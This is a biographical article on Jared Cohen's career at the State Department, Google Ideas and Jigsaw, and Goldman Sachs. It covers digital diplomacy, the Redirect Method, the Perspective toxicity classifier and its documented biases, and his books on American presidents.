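# Jared Cohen: his career at the State Department, Google and Goldman Sachs

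## Education and the State Department, to 2010

Jared Cohen (born 1981) is an American writer and executive. He is president of global affairs at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, which advises the bank's clients on geopolitics and technology. He began his career at the State Department, where he served on the Policy Planning Staff from 2006 to 2010 under Condoleezza Rice and then Hillary Clinton.

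The Policy Planning Staff, the department's internal think tank, advises the secretary of state on long-term strategy. Dean Acheson, Harry Truman's secretary of state, wanted the staff to look far enough ahead to see "the emerging form of things to come", as quoted in a 2009 American Prospect article about Cohen and his colleagues. In an interview for the Wilson Center, one former director described the more practical task of connecting the secretary's priorities with the bureaus in Washington and the embassies abroad. Staff members usually have long records in diplomacy or scholarship. Cohen joined at 24, the youngest member in the staff's history, and his only previous experience at the department was a student internship.

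### Stanford, Oxford and two books

Cohen studied history and political science at Stanford, with a minor in African studies, and graduated in 2004. In *Students Remind Me Why I Love This Job*, Stanford's then president, Hennessy (2004), described him as a fluent Swahili speaker who had worked and traveled in 21 African countries. Cohen had won a Rhodes scholarship in November 2003, according to the Stanford News Service's *Five students selected as Marshall scholars* (2003). He planned to do a doctorate in African studies at Oxford, but his interest had shifted to Iran by the time he left for England. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Jared A. Cohen* page lists his Oxford degree as a master's in international relations.

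His first book, *One Hundred Days of Silence: America and the Rwanda Genocide*, grew out of his undergraduate thesis. On a trip to Rwanda to track gorillas, he heard accounts of the 1994 killings. According to Stanford Magazine's *Diplomacy 2.0* (2010), he then crossed the closed border into Congo, hidden in a truckload of bananas, and interviewed three Hutu perpetrators. The thesis, whose main title was *The Absence of Decision-Making*, won a Stanford prize, according to Hennessy. It began with the Arusha process, the peace talks between Rwanda's government and Tutsi-led rebels that led to a 1993 accord. Cohen follows American policy from those talks through the genocide, which killed an estimated 800,000 people, and asks why neither the United States nor anyone else intervened. As the title suggests, he blames indifference and the lack of any real decision in Washington more than a considered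 choice to stay out.

Cohen's second book, *Children of Jihad* (2007), is an account of his travels in Iran, Syria, Lebanon and Iraq. He went to Iran as an Oxford student to interview opposition leaders, officials and reformers. He later told Larson (2010), in the Foreign Policy interview *State Department Innovator Goes to Google*, that Revolutionary Guards came into his room at night and found the list of people he wanted to see. That ended his research, and he spent the rest of his time looking for Iranians of his own age.

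The book describes drinking parties in Tehran, fast food with young Hezbollah supporters in Beirut, and conversations in Palestinian refugee camps. Cohen has often retold a scene from a busy crossroads in Shiraz, in southern Iran, where young people stood looking at their phones. They were using Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to exchange messages with strangers nearby, and one of them told Cohen that nobody over 30 knew what it was. About two thirds of Iranians were under 30. Cohen concluded that he had come to study the wrong opposition and that the young were the real one. He called the internet "their democratic society", said they had learned to get around surveillance, and ended by telling American readers that they could reach these young people.

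The book also contains a good deal of contrary evidence. A long, skeptical 2010 essay in the London Review of Books noted that one respondent to a survey Cohen handed out in Lebanon wrote that he wanted to see America destroyed. Others told Cohen that Western military intervention would make things worse. Cohen himself told Larson that even in Shiraz, most of the messages were about parties and bands, and only one or two people were doing anything loosely political. His evidence supports the claim that many young Iranians disliked their government and liked Western culture, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that they would act together against the state, or that the state would stay ignorant of their tools.

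### Counter-radicalization under Condoleezza Rice

Rice had met Cohen while she was national security adviser. The United States had no embassy in Tehran, and first-hand reporting on young Iranians was scarce. Rice later said that Cohen had insights into Iran that the government lacked, and that she asked him for a memo she could send to President George W. Bush. *Digital Diplomat*, a 2011 profile from Moffly Lifestyle Media, repeats her account. Cohen told Maclean's in 2013 (*In conversation with Google’s ideas man*) that Rice and Bush wanted to encourage democratic movements and so saw the point of what he told them about technology and young people.

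His main subject was counter-radicalization, the effort to keep people from joining violent extremist movements. He found his model in Colombia. In early 2008 Oscar Morales, an unemployed engineer, started a Facebook group against the FARC, a guerrilla army notorious for kidnapping. Within weeks the group had organized marches on a single day in as many as 200 cities. Stanford Magazine gives an estimate of 2 million marchers, but Cohen said 12 million in a talk reported by Moffly Lifestyle Media. Cohen wrote to Morales on Facebook and went to Colombia to meet him.

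Cohen and James Glassman, the under secretary for public diplomacy, then helped to set up the Alliance for Youth Movements, a nonprofit clearinghouse for activists who used social media. Howcast, a New York producer of instructional videos, helped to organize it. Seventeen organizations from 15 countries came to its first conference in New York in 2008, and by 2010 it was working with more than 40 groups. Glassman reasoned that the government could bring people together around causes that suited American strategy and leave the talking to them. This approach appealed at the time because Congress had granted the department $75 million for propaganda and for opponents of the Iranian regime, and the open spending was creating opposition as well as support.

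Colombia was a favorable case, however, because its elected government was on the marchers' side and was fighting the same guerrillas. Cohen and his colleagues soon applied the lesson to countries where the government was the marchers' opponent and controlled the phone network.

Cohen was one of the few policy planners under Rice who stayed on after Barack Obama's election. He told Moffly Lifestyle Media that he had to prove himself from the beginning and that plenty of people disliked him. He had two allies. Alec Ross, who had worked on Obama's campaign and became Clinton's senior adviser for innovation, read Cohen's work and decided to make him a partner. Anne-Marie Slaughter, the new director of policy planning, had written as an academic about a networked world. There was also a political reason to keep him. According to the London Review of Books, outreach through social media, reworked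 as a campaign for internet freedom, fitted Obama's promise of a friendlier American foreign policy.

### 21st-century statecraft

The State Department under Clinton called its use of the internet, mobile phones and technology companies in diplomacy "21st-century statecraft". The department's *21st Century Statecraft* page presents it as a complement to traditional foreign policy tools. Cohen disliked the common view that it meant diplomats with Twitter accounts, which he told Larson was only public diplomacy in a new form. He was more interested in technology that connected people to each other and, above all, to resources such as mobile banking or remote medical advice. He saw government as a matchmaker between people who had tools and people who had problems.

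After the Haitian earthquake of January 2010, Cohen co-chaired the State Department's task force on technology for the relief effort and helped launch a text-message fundraising campaign that raised $34 million in a week. An earlier scheme that let Americans give $5 by text to refugees from Pakistan's Swat Valley went from idea to official program in less than a week.

Cohen was one of several people behind the approach. He chaired the Policy Planning Staff's working group on it, as Route Fifty's *With social media, State embraces disruption* (2010) noted, but Ross ran much of the program and called Clinton herself the driver. Richard Boly and a group of foreign service officers did related work in the department's Office of eDiplomacy. The Associated Press's Lee (2009) reported in *Hillary Clinton, e-diplomat, embraces new media* that Clinton's team was building on projects from the Bush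 years. Brookings' *Baked In and Wired* repeats a later count of more than 150 people working on digital diplomacy in 25 units of the department.

The technology delegations were the part most closely tied to Cohen. In April 2009 he took the first one to Baghdad, with nine people from the private sector, including Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey and representatives of Google and YouTube. They met ministers, American troops, phone companies, academics and students. Cohen told Larson that the hypothesis was "very simple" and that bringing together people who knew tools and people who knew Iraq might produce something new. The trip led to internships in the United States for young Iraqi engineers, at companies such as Twitter and AT&T. The Iraqi government also set up a YouTube channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley luminaries become technology ambassadors to Russia* (2010).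 Google photographed the whole of the national museum to create a virtual version, because the museum was too dangerous to open to the public.

The journalist Jonathan Last told the museum story differently in the Washington Examiner's *Tweeting While Tehran Burns* (2009). In his version, a museum official told the visitors that the building had no security system or fire alarm, and one visitor asked whether it had a website. Both accounts can be true. The visitors offered the help they could. Cohen said that such projects would not "change the face of Iraq" and called them pilots that someone might later scale up.

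A delegation to Mexico followed in 2009. That autumn Cohen and Ross went to eastern Congo, where Clinton had asked them to look for technology that might help combat sexual violence. Ross recalled that Cohen left the official motorcade, spent an afternoon talking in Swahili to corrupt policemen, and learned that they were paid late or only in part, which gave them little reason to do their jobs. The department and the Congolese began to explore a system for paying salaries by mobile phone.

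In February 2010 Cohen led a group to Russia with Howard Solomon of the National Security Council and Aneesh Chopra, the White House's chief technology officer. The group included Dorsey, the actor Ashton Kutcher and eBay's chief executive, John Donahoe. In Novosibirsk they met students whose questions had been written in advance. Cohen messaged the panel, telling them to shake things up, and when the moderator tried to close the meeting he announced that the Americans would stay another 45 minutes. The delegation came home with 21 agreed actions, including online mentors for children in orphanages and anonymous message boards for reporting human trafficking. When reports on the trip were written that spring, it was not yet known how many of these would be carried out.

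The June 2010 trip to Syria had the clearest strategic purpose. According to a news story in Clinton's released emails (hosted by The Black Vault, 2015), Washington hoped to use President Bashar al-Assad's wish for a modern economy to weaken Syria's alliance with Iran, and to open up Syrian politics by helping information flow. Cohen's and Ross's tweets got more public attention. Cohen praised a frappuccino at a university near Damascus, and Ross announced that Cohen had challenged the telecoms minister to a cake-eating contest. The Columbia Journalism Review called the messages tone-deaf. Less than a year later, Assad was using force to put down an uprising, and he remained Iran's ally.

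The New York Times Magazine profiled Cohen and Ross in July 2010. *US digital diplomacy*, an academic response from the New Political Communication Unit, argued that the department still treated new media as a way to push out an American message and gave too little thought to what foreign publics wanted to discuss.

### The Twitter request of June 2009

Iran held a presidential election on 12 June 2009. The authorities declared the incumbent, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, the winner, and supporters of Mir Hossein Mousavi, a losing candidate, filled the streets, alleging fraud. The government blocked text messages. On 15 June, Mousavi's Twitter account warned followers that the service was about to shut down for maintenance. The timing suited Americans, who would be asleep, but the outage would fall during the day in Tehran.

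Cohen was following the protests from Washington. He emailed Dorsey, whom he had taken to Baghdad two months earlier, to say how important the service had become and suggest delaying the work. Twitter moved it to late Tuesday afternoon, 1:30 on Wednesday morning in Tehran, according to a New York Times report reproduced in NDN's *More on the State Department and Social Media*. It is uncertain how much the email influenced the change. In its announcement, Twitter attributed the delay to its partners' recognition of the service's role in Iran. A day later, co-founder Biz Stone distanced the company from the State Department's request, according to Burns and Eltham's *Twitter Free Iran*.

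Cohen had acted on his own initiative and against the president's line. Obama had said in his Cairo speech days earlier that the CIA had helped to overthrow an elected Iranian government in 1953, and he did not want the United States to appear to meddle in this election. His aides feared that any American involvement would help the regime to discredit the protesters. The administration publicly stood by Cohen. The department's spokesman, P.J. Crowley, said that the request fitted a national policy of supporting free expression, and that it had come three days after the vote, when the protests were well under way. But Ryan Lizza reported in The New Yorker in 2011 that White House officials were privately furious that Cohen had broken the non-interference rule. In a radio interview with Hugh Hewitt about the article (*New Yorker's Ryan Lizza On Barack Obama Foreign Policy, The Consequentialist*,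 2011), Lizza added that someone at the White House called the episode "Twittergate". Clinton, by contrast, spoke proudly to Lizza about Cohen's move. Some of Obama's advisers came to regret the hands-off policy, and Lizza thought that this regret influenced how they handled the Egyptian protests of 2011.

Cohen said in his defense that he had not acted inside Iran or ordered Twitter to do anything. "They could have said no", he told Moffly Lifestyle Media. He was right that he had not given an order. His point about not acting inside Iran is weaker, because the Iranian government could accuse Washington of interference without an American official in the country, and it immediately did.

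The evidence suggests that Twitter played little part in organizing the protests. The social media firm Sysomos counted 19,235 accounts in Iran in 2009, about 0.03 per cent of the population, and al-Jazeera's researchers could find only 60 active in Tehran during the demonstrations and six after the crackdown. These figures, which the London Review of Books collected, are rough because many foreign sympathizers had changed their stated location to Tehran, which inflates any count by location. Nearly all of the traffic at the peak Last cited, 220,000 tweets an hour about Iran, must have come from outside the country. Most protesters heard about rallies by word of mouth and, while the network was working, by text message.

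Twitter did more to carry news out of Iran. The authorities had forbidden foreign correspondents to cover demonstrations without permission. Tweets and videos filled part of the gap, although they were mixed with rumors, including a false report of Mousavi's arrest. Cohen said he had wanted to protect "a critical information bridge", which is a more modest and defensible claim than the talk of a Twitter revolution.

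Last's argument in August 2009 was mainly about that talk. He observed that the revolutionaries of 1979 had brought down the shah without any of these tools, and he thought that the Western enthusiasts who turned their profile pictures green cared more about feeling involved than about results. Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, made the more serious charge that the enthusiasm did harm. He had himself written of a Twitter revolution in Moldova that April. In *The Net Delusion* (2011) he argued that social networks let the police easily learn the connections between activists, which the KGB had once used torture to obtain. In Iran the authorities sent threatening texts to known protesters, and a pro-government website posted photographs of demonstrators and asked readers to identify them. Morozov thought an open alliance between the State Department and the companies made this worse. *The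 Digital Dictatorship*, the Benton Institute's summary of an earlier essay of his, says the alliance gave Tehran a reason to suspect every Twitter user.

The failure of Haystack, a program designed to hide Iranians' internet use from the police, confirmed part of the warning. The State Department gave it a rare export license in March 2010. Independent examiners found it unsafe, and its makers admitted this in September.

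Defenders of the policy included Republican Senator Richard Lugar, who wrote in Foreign Policy in January 2010 that thousands of Iranian protesters had communicated and organized through Twitter, and that the department should do more of the same. But according to the State Department email that circulated his article, also among the papers at The Black Vault (2015), he had more or less cut and pasted the department's own public comments.

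Cohen answered the critics in his interview with Larson. He said that the Iranian police arrest people for dissent and would do so whatever tools the dissenters used, so one should blame the circumstances rather than the tools. He described himself as a "techno-pragmatist" who worried about the downsides. He told Moffly Lifestyle Media that the debate was pointless, since the number of mobile phones in the world had grown from 907 million to 5 billion in ten years. Neither reply fully answers Morozov, who accepted that the technology was spreading and asked who gained from it. A repressive state may want to arrest the same people either way, but it can find more of them when they have made their friendships public. Cohen's stronger example was the phone video of a young woman, Neda Agha-Soltan, being shot at a protest. It did not change the election result, but it forced governments around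 the world to comment on the killing.

Cohen left the department on 2 September 2010 to become the first director of Google Ideas. He told Larson that he preferred a company partly because the State Department did not have a couple of hundred engineers who could build things, and because it was better for someone other than the government to act on some sensitive subjects.

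## Google Ideas and Jigsaw, 2010 to 2022

Cohen started at Google in mid-October 2010. He had already taken Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, to Iraq with a technology delegation, and the two had just written an essay for Foreign Affairs, "The Digital Disruption". NDN's *Google's Foreign Policy* (2010) summarized the essay's theme as technology's potential to move power from states to individual citizens, and called this view typical of both men.

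Schmidt's interest in a think tank seems to have followed from the same idea. A company whose products changed how governments and citizens dealt with each other had good reason to study those changes, and its engineers could build something in response. That is why it was called a "think/do tank", a name Slaughter had also used for the Policy Planning Staff.

Fortune (2010) reported in August that Cohen would apply technology to the problems of the developing world from an office in New York. A few weeks later Cohen gave Larson a longer list of subjects, which included counterterrorism, counter-radicalization and nonproliferation. He modeled Google Ideas on the Policy Planning Staff. He said Google Ideas would put together a team of people with different resources and perspectives for each problem, rather than pool all of Google's resources.

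Accounts differ on who founded the unit and when. The Berggruen Institute's *Jared Cohen* page calls him the founder, some accounts credit Schmidt alone, and Maclean's put the launch in 2011. Jigsaw's website, as quoted by the research blog beSpacific, credited Schmidt and Cohen with creating the unit in 2010. Cohen's interview with Larson in September 2010 supports that date. Since Schmidt approached Cohen with the job, "co-founder" is the fairest description of Cohen's role.

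Google Ideas held conferences and built a few tools in its first years. In 2013 it worked with the universities of Texas and Chicago on Constitute, a searchable collection of national constitutions for people drafting new ones. The same year it announced Project Shield, a free service that protects news, election and human rights websites from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it fails. Traffic to a protected site passes through Google's servers, which filter out attacks and store copies of pages to reduce the load on the site. In 2016 Project Shield brought the security journalist Brian Krebs's blog back online after an attack of unprecedented size.

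On 16 February 2016, Schmidt announced that Google Ideas would become a technology incubator named Jigsaw, with Cohen as its president (Reisinger, 2016, *Google's Plan To Fight 'Violent Extremism'*). The unit also moved from Google to Alphabet, the parent company Google had created the year before. VentureBeat called it a standalone incubator, but MediaPost's *Google Ideas Rebrands As Jigsaw* reported that it was not yet a separate Alphabet unit. More importantly, its work shifted from research and conferences toward products. Jigsaw returned to Google in 2020, and Cohen ran it until 2022.

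### The Redirect Method

The Redirect Method continued the counter-radicalization work Cohen had begun under Rice. Jigsaw developed it with Moonshot CVE, a British company, and aimed it first at people drawn to the Islamic State. It relies on ordinary search advertising, in which an advertiser chooses keywords and Google shows the advert to people who search for them. The Radicalisation Awareness Network's *The Redirect Method* (2023) lists its components as indicators of risk (such as keywords), the adverts they trigger, and the content the adverts lead to.

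People who searched for an Islamic State slogan saw an advert next to the usual results. Clicking on it opened a YouTube channel of videos in English or Arabic. Jigsaw and Moonshot selected existing videos, many of them not made as propaganda against the group, and matched them to particular recruiting claims. Ross Frenett, Moonshot's co-founder, told WNYC Studios that people interested in the group's military success might see its defeats, or its fighters mishandling their weapons. Yasmin Green, Jigsaw's head of research and development, told reporters that the adverts were not meant to sound judgmental or moralistic, according to Android Authority. Jigsaw and Moonshot also had a practical reason to match the content closely to the search, since people tend to leave quickly when an advert leads to something very different from what they were looking for.

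The pilot project, including preparation, lasted from August 2015 to March 2016, and the adverts ran for eight weeks from January. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Google aims to disrupt the Islamic State propaganda machine* reports more than 1,000 keywords, while Android Authority reports more than 1,700. The keywords included slogans and the names of buildings in provinces Islamic State controlled. The campaign reached about 320,000 people. New Tactics in Human Rights' *The Redirect Method* lists 263,000 Arabic users and nearly 58,000 English users, and reports that people watched more than half a million minutes of the 116 videos. Users clicked on the adverts three to four times as often as on an average advert. Jigsaw also said that those who clicked watched for more than twice as long as YouTube viewers generally do, though this comparison covered only the most effective playlists.

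These advertising statistics show that the campaign got people to look. Half a million minutes among 320,000 people comes to about a minute and a half each. Journalists, students and worried relatives can search for the same keywords as potential recruits, so Android Authority went too far in describing all 320,000 as people believed to be at imminent risk of indoctrination. The figures also do not measure what anyone thought or did afterwards. When WNYC's interviewer asked Frenett for evidence of changed minds or behavior, he began his answer with the number of people reached. The Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group, likewise criticized Google for measuring success by views and clicks.

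The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, evaluated the method in 2018. According to the abstract on the website of VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, the adverts showed alternatives to people searching for jihadist or far-right material. People clicked at about the normal rate for the industry, a more modest result than the pilot's. RAND did not measure the effect on attitudes or behavior, and suggested asking former extremists to help judge how the audience might respond. *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) found 30 evaluations of 25 live campaigns and concluded that evidence of effectiveness remained limited.

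YouTube nevertheless called the model "proven" and built the idea into its own search, which showed a playlist of opposing videos for certain keywords. Moonshot later used the method in more than 39 countries.

One of its later campaigns, with the Anti-Defamation League in 2020, showed how much the choice of videos matters. It directed Americans who searched for armed groups to a video by a YouTube commentator who turned out to have a felony conviction and to have written in support of anarchism. More than 600 people may have seen the video, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Effort to stem online extremism accidentally pushed people toward an anarchist* (2021). Moonshot admitted that its vetting had failed. Jigsaw did not run this campaign, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had to answer for it before Congress.

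### Perspective

Jigsaw and Google launched Perspective in February 2017, after research with the Wikimedia Foundation on harassment at Wikipedia. A publisher's software sends this free service a comment and gets back a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. The publisher can then hold high-scoring comments for a moderator, warn the writer, or let readers filter what they see. The New York Times used Jigsaw's technology to open many more of its articles to comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers on the service, reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

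Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The model behind Perspective was trained on examples to recognize such comments. For the early English version, at least ten people rated each training comment on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", according to *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (2018).

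Lees, Sorensen and colleagues at Jigsaw and Google Research described a newer version in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022). It reads a comment as bytes, the numerical codes in which computers store text, and has no fixed list of words, so it is harder to fool with misspellings and emojis. At each position, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to blend the blocks into a single representation. A transformer, the kind of neural network also used in chatbots, then relates the parts of the comment to each other, and a final layer turns the result into the toxicity score.

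The team first trained this version to fill in missing stretches of text, using web pages in many languages and about 4.6 billion comments and messages. They then trained it on 38 million records that people had labeled for toxicity, most of them in English. The finished model was small enough to return scores quickly.

The score is the model's estimate of how likely a comment is to be toxic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that a comment is twice as offensive as one that scores 0.4. Jigsaw calibrated the scale on a set of comments of which half were toxic, a much higher share than most websites would expect. Users had to choose their own cut-off, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often did not explain their choice.

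Problems appeared soon after the launch. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that in August 2017 "I am a woman" scored twice as high as "I am a man", and that adding words such as "gay" raised the score further. The main cause was the selection of training comments. Most of those that mentioned race, religion or gender were abusive, so the model had seen too few harmless ones to learn that the words themselves were neutral. Jigsaw published its own tests of the problem, added training data and ran a public competition to reduce the bias. The scores improved, and Hartmann and colleagues call Jigsaw's openness rare among commercial providers.

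Other errors were harder to remove. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of 571 posts. Perspective underrated anti-Black posts in much the same way as raters who held more racist beliefs, and its scores for African American English were closer to the judgments of white raters. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In another test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. In *Critical Perspectives* (2023), Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins tested the service on deliberately difficult sentences after the 2022 update and reported "troubling shortcomings".

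Perspective scores text without information about who is speaking to whom, so it can misclassify a reclaimed slur, or a reply that condemns hate speech, as abuse. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering each version. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts for testing language models, 49 per cent fewer counted as toxic, although the text had not changed. Developers of language models had used Perspective both to remove toxic text from training data and to grade the finished models, so the same mistakes could enter at both stages and go unnoticed.

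The alternatives were not clearly better. In tests on real social media posts, Perspective did poorly at finding hate speech but still outperformed academic models. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. The tool was reasonable for helping moderators who would read the flagged comments anyway, but much less suited to removing comments automatically or to scientific measurement.

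Perspective was still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the end of service at 31 December and cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users after February and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

### The New Digital Age and the Syria email

Schmidt and Cohen expanded their Foreign Affairs essay into a book, *The New Digital Age* (2013). They argued that technology will reshape the relationship between states and their citizens as another five billion people come online. They traveled to repressive and unstable countries and interviewed activists, political leaders and entrepreneurs. They predicted new forms of terrorism, war and identity theft, but Claremont McKenna College's *Hiram Chodosh speaking with Jared Cohen and Eric Schmidt* describes their overall outlook as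 hopeful. The book was a New York Times bestseller.

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, objected to the politics of *The New Digital Age*. He wrote that Schmidt and Cohen preached the use of technology to remake other nations in the image of "the world's dominant superpower", whether or not those nations wanted this, and could not see how much power they were helping to centralize. The book's passages on war and crime show that Schmidt and Cohen did not think technology was always benign, but they don't address Assange's concern about who would control it.

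Morozov, who had criticized Cohen's work on Iran, reviewed the book in The New Republic and wrote that it took striking examples out of context. For instance, the book praised a plan to give tablets to children in Ethiopia without mentioning that the plan followed One Laptop Per Child, an earlier and much larger project that he considered one of the best-known failures of its kind. He called the book "irresponsible futurology". This is the more damaging review, because predictions based on promising pilots are reliable only if similar pilots have succeeded.

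Cohen's unit built Password Alert for Syrian activists whom pro-government hackers had targeted. The tool warns people when they are about to give their password to a fake website. The unit's Project Shield exists because attackers can cheaply silence a small news site. Both tools support the claim that technology was changing the relationship between states and citizens, but neither suggests that the change favored citizens.

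In July 2012 Cohen emailed members of Clinton's team to say that his own team would launch a tool that Sunday to "publicly track and map the defections in Syria" and show which parts of the government the defectors were leaving. The US administration had called on Assad to step down in 2011, and critics later took the email as proof that Washington was using Google to overthrow him.

The email shows that Cohen still told his former colleagues about his plans before the public heard of them, and that he chose a project that fitted American policy. When he left the department, he described his move as "a continuation of the friendships, partnerships, and collaborations" he had enjoyed there, according to Nextgov's *Cementing the State-Silicon Valley Relationship* (2010). But in the email he was announcing something his team had already decided to do. It is good evidence of a close personal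 network but poor evidence that Cohen took orders from the government, because it contains no government request and no sign that the government paid for the tool or directed the work. It also does not mention Google's other business.

### Staff complaints and cuts at Jigsaw

In 2019 Vice's technology site, Motherboard, published a report on Jigsaw based on interviews with current and former employees. They described a toxic workplace, poor leadership, complaints to human resources that led to nothing, and retaliation against people who spoke up. They also said Jigsaw had repeatedly failed to keep its staff, particularly women engineers and researchers. In their view, leaders had undermined well-meaning employees, and the organization had done little to improve the internet despite its excellent press.

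That last charge fits some of the products better than others. Project Shield kept websites online, and publishers used Perspective on a very large scale. The Redirect Method, however, attracted wide attention without evidence that it changed anyone's mind. The products have no bearing on the complaints about how Cohen and other managers treated their staff.

Green succeeded Cohen as chief executive in July 2022. In January 2023 Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts. Forbes reported soon afterwards, citing unnamed former employees, that Jigsaw had lost between a third and a half of its roughly 50 staff. At least one of the former employees called the remaining team a "skeleton crew". The company gave no figures for Jigsaw and did not tell the laid-off staff why it had chosen them. Jigsaw earned no revenue, so it had probably always depended on support from senior executives.

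### Techno-democracies and the Security Council

By 2020 Cohen was writing less about conflict between citizens and their governments and more about rivalry between states. That autumn he and Richard Fontaine, the head of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published "Uniting the Techno-Democracies" in Foreign Affairs. They proposed a group of twelve technologically advanced democracies, the T-12, that would work together on technology policy to compete with China. They argued that China could pursue a single national strategy, while the democracies had greater combined resources but no regular forum for coordinating them.

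Joe Biden took office a few months after the article appeared, promising to repair American alliances. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the article gave the first detailed account of the idea, and that Antony Blinken, the new secretary of state, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, strongly backed it. The administration adopted much of the thinking but never set up a T-12. The fixed list of members also left open what to do about countries that did not want to choose a side. Cohen later took up that question, calling such countries geopolitical swing states.

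In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Cohen addressed the UN Security Council while still head of Jigsaw. He described Russia's cyberattacks and disinformation in Ukraine as a "crystal ball" for what other countries could expect. He urged governments to reduce hostility and agree on "some kind of deterrence doctrine for the cyber domain", meaning a shared understanding of which attacks would bring a response, to discourage states from launching them.

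## Books on American presidents, and public honors

Cohen wrote his books on American presidents while working full-time as an executive. *Accidental Presidents*, about men who became president without winning a presidential election, came out in April 2019, when he was running Jigsaw. *Life After Power*, about what presidents do after they leave office, came out in February 2024, eighteen months after he joined Goldman Sachs. The subject had little to do with either employer and was closer to his history degree and to *One Hundred Days of Silence*, his study of how officials in Washington had failed to make a decision.

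### Accidental Presidents

Eight vice presidents have taken over because the president died: John Tyler (1841), Millard Fillmore (1850), Andrew Johnson (1865), Chester Arthur (1881), Theodore Roosevelt (1901), Calvin Coolidge (1923), Harry Truman (1945) and Lyndon Johnson (1963). Four of their predecessors were assassinated and four died of natural causes. Cohen leaves out Gerald Ford, who became president when Richard Nixon resigned.

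Cohen argues that "the matter of succession has been trivialized by voters, candidates, and lawmakers", a line quoted in the Publishers Weekly review of *Accidental Presidents*. Lawmakers long left two gaps in the Constitution. It did not make clear whether a vice president became president or only carried out the duties of the office. Tyler insisted that he was president, and his successors followed his example. It also provided no way to appoint a new vice president, so the post stayed empty until the next election. The Twenty-Fifth Amendment settled both matters in 1967. By then, the New York Journal of Books review notes, the country had gone through all eight successions.

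Cohen also criticizes how candidates pick their running mates, which the amendment did not change. Until the mid-20th century, party leaders usually made the choice, looking for someone who could win votes where the presidential candidate was weak. Presidential candidates now choose for themselves, but Cohen thinks their motives are little better. He told the former prosecutor Preet Bharara, on a CAFE podcast, that they still try to win a state or please a constituency, although there is no historical evidence that this works. He said they also want someone dull and safe who won't upstage or embarrass them. Cohen called the result a "JV version" of the candidate, referring to junior varsity, a school's second-string team.

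Lyndon Johnson is an awkward case for the claim about evidence. John F. Kennedy chose him as his running mate to help win Texas, and narrowly won it. Nobody can know whether Kennedy would have won the state with someone else.

The chapter on Andrew Johnson shows the argument most clearly. In 1864 Abraham Lincoln was seeking a second term during the Civil War and had good reason to fear defeat. His vice president, Hannibal Hamlin, came from Maine, which the Republicans could expect to win anyway. Johnson was a Democrat from Tennessee and the only senator from a seceding state who had stayed loyal to the Union and kept his seat. With him on the ticket, the party could appeal to Democrats who supported the war. Historians still disagree about how hard Lincoln pushed for the change.

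These were good qualifications for winning an election, but they gave little idea of how Johnson would govern a defeated South. Six weeks after the inauguration, John Wilkes Booth shot Lincoln, and Johnson had to oversee Reconstruction, the effort to bring the southern states back into the Union and settle the rights of about four million freed slaves. He let former Confederates return to power and vetoed a civil rights bill, but Congress overrode the veto. Cohen writes that the "consequences for civil rights were devastating", and Shelf Awareness' *Accidental Presidents* (2019) quotes him calling Johnson's succession "the biggest catastrophe of the eight".

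The House of Representatives impeached Johnson in 1868, and the Senate came within one vote of removing him. Because the vice presidency was vacant, Benjamin Wade, the Senate's president pro tempore, was next in line, and he also had a vote in the trial.

In an interview with CNN's Fareed Zakaria, Cohen agreed it was puzzling that the president many people rank as the best had the worst as his deputy. He said it was tempting to look back on the history of succession and conclude that the country had been lucky.

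Cohen counts only two of the eight, Theodore Roosevelt and Truman, as successes, and their parties chose them no more carefully than the others. Republican bosses made Roosevelt vice president to get him out of New York, where he was in their way. At the 1900 convention, only Roosevelt himself voted against his nomination. Truman did not want the nomination in 1944, and Franklin Roosevelt, who was probably already dying, did not much care who got it as long as the ticket won. Arthur owed his career to political patronage and spent most of his vice presidency trying to sabotage James Garfield's agenda, yet as president he reformed the civil service.

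The same careless method of choosing vice presidents produced good presidents as well as bad ones. Eight cases are also too few to show that accidental presidents do worse than elected ones, and historians rank James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, who both won their elections, near the bottom too. Cohen's evidence better supports a more modest claim, that the parties take a large risk without thinking about it. His last chapter, on presidents who nearly died in office, supports this claim with the failed attempts to kill Truman, Ford and Ronald Reagan, and the illnesses of several others, including Dwight Eisenhower, who had three medical emergencies as president.

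Reviewers generally enjoyed the stories in *Accidental Presidents*. New York Journal of Books thought the chapters on the lesser-known presidents were the best, and Booklist said that nobody had treated the subject in such depth. The Guardian, which interviewed Cohen in 2019, described his subjects as men who stepped up when their president was "removed by fate". Publishers Weekly, however, called the book "entertaining but clunky". Simon & Schuster's page for the book omits "clunky" from its blurb of that review and quotes "colorful", "clear and engaging" and "confidently told".

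### Life After Power and Speaking of America

Cohen told PBS (2024) that an ex-president is "a feature of a democracy, not a bug". He writes that former presidents keep "a kind of power" and can sometimes achieve more than they did in office. Alexander Hamilton was less optimistic and worried that former leaders would wander among the people like ghosts, according to Simon & Schuster's page for *Life After Power*.

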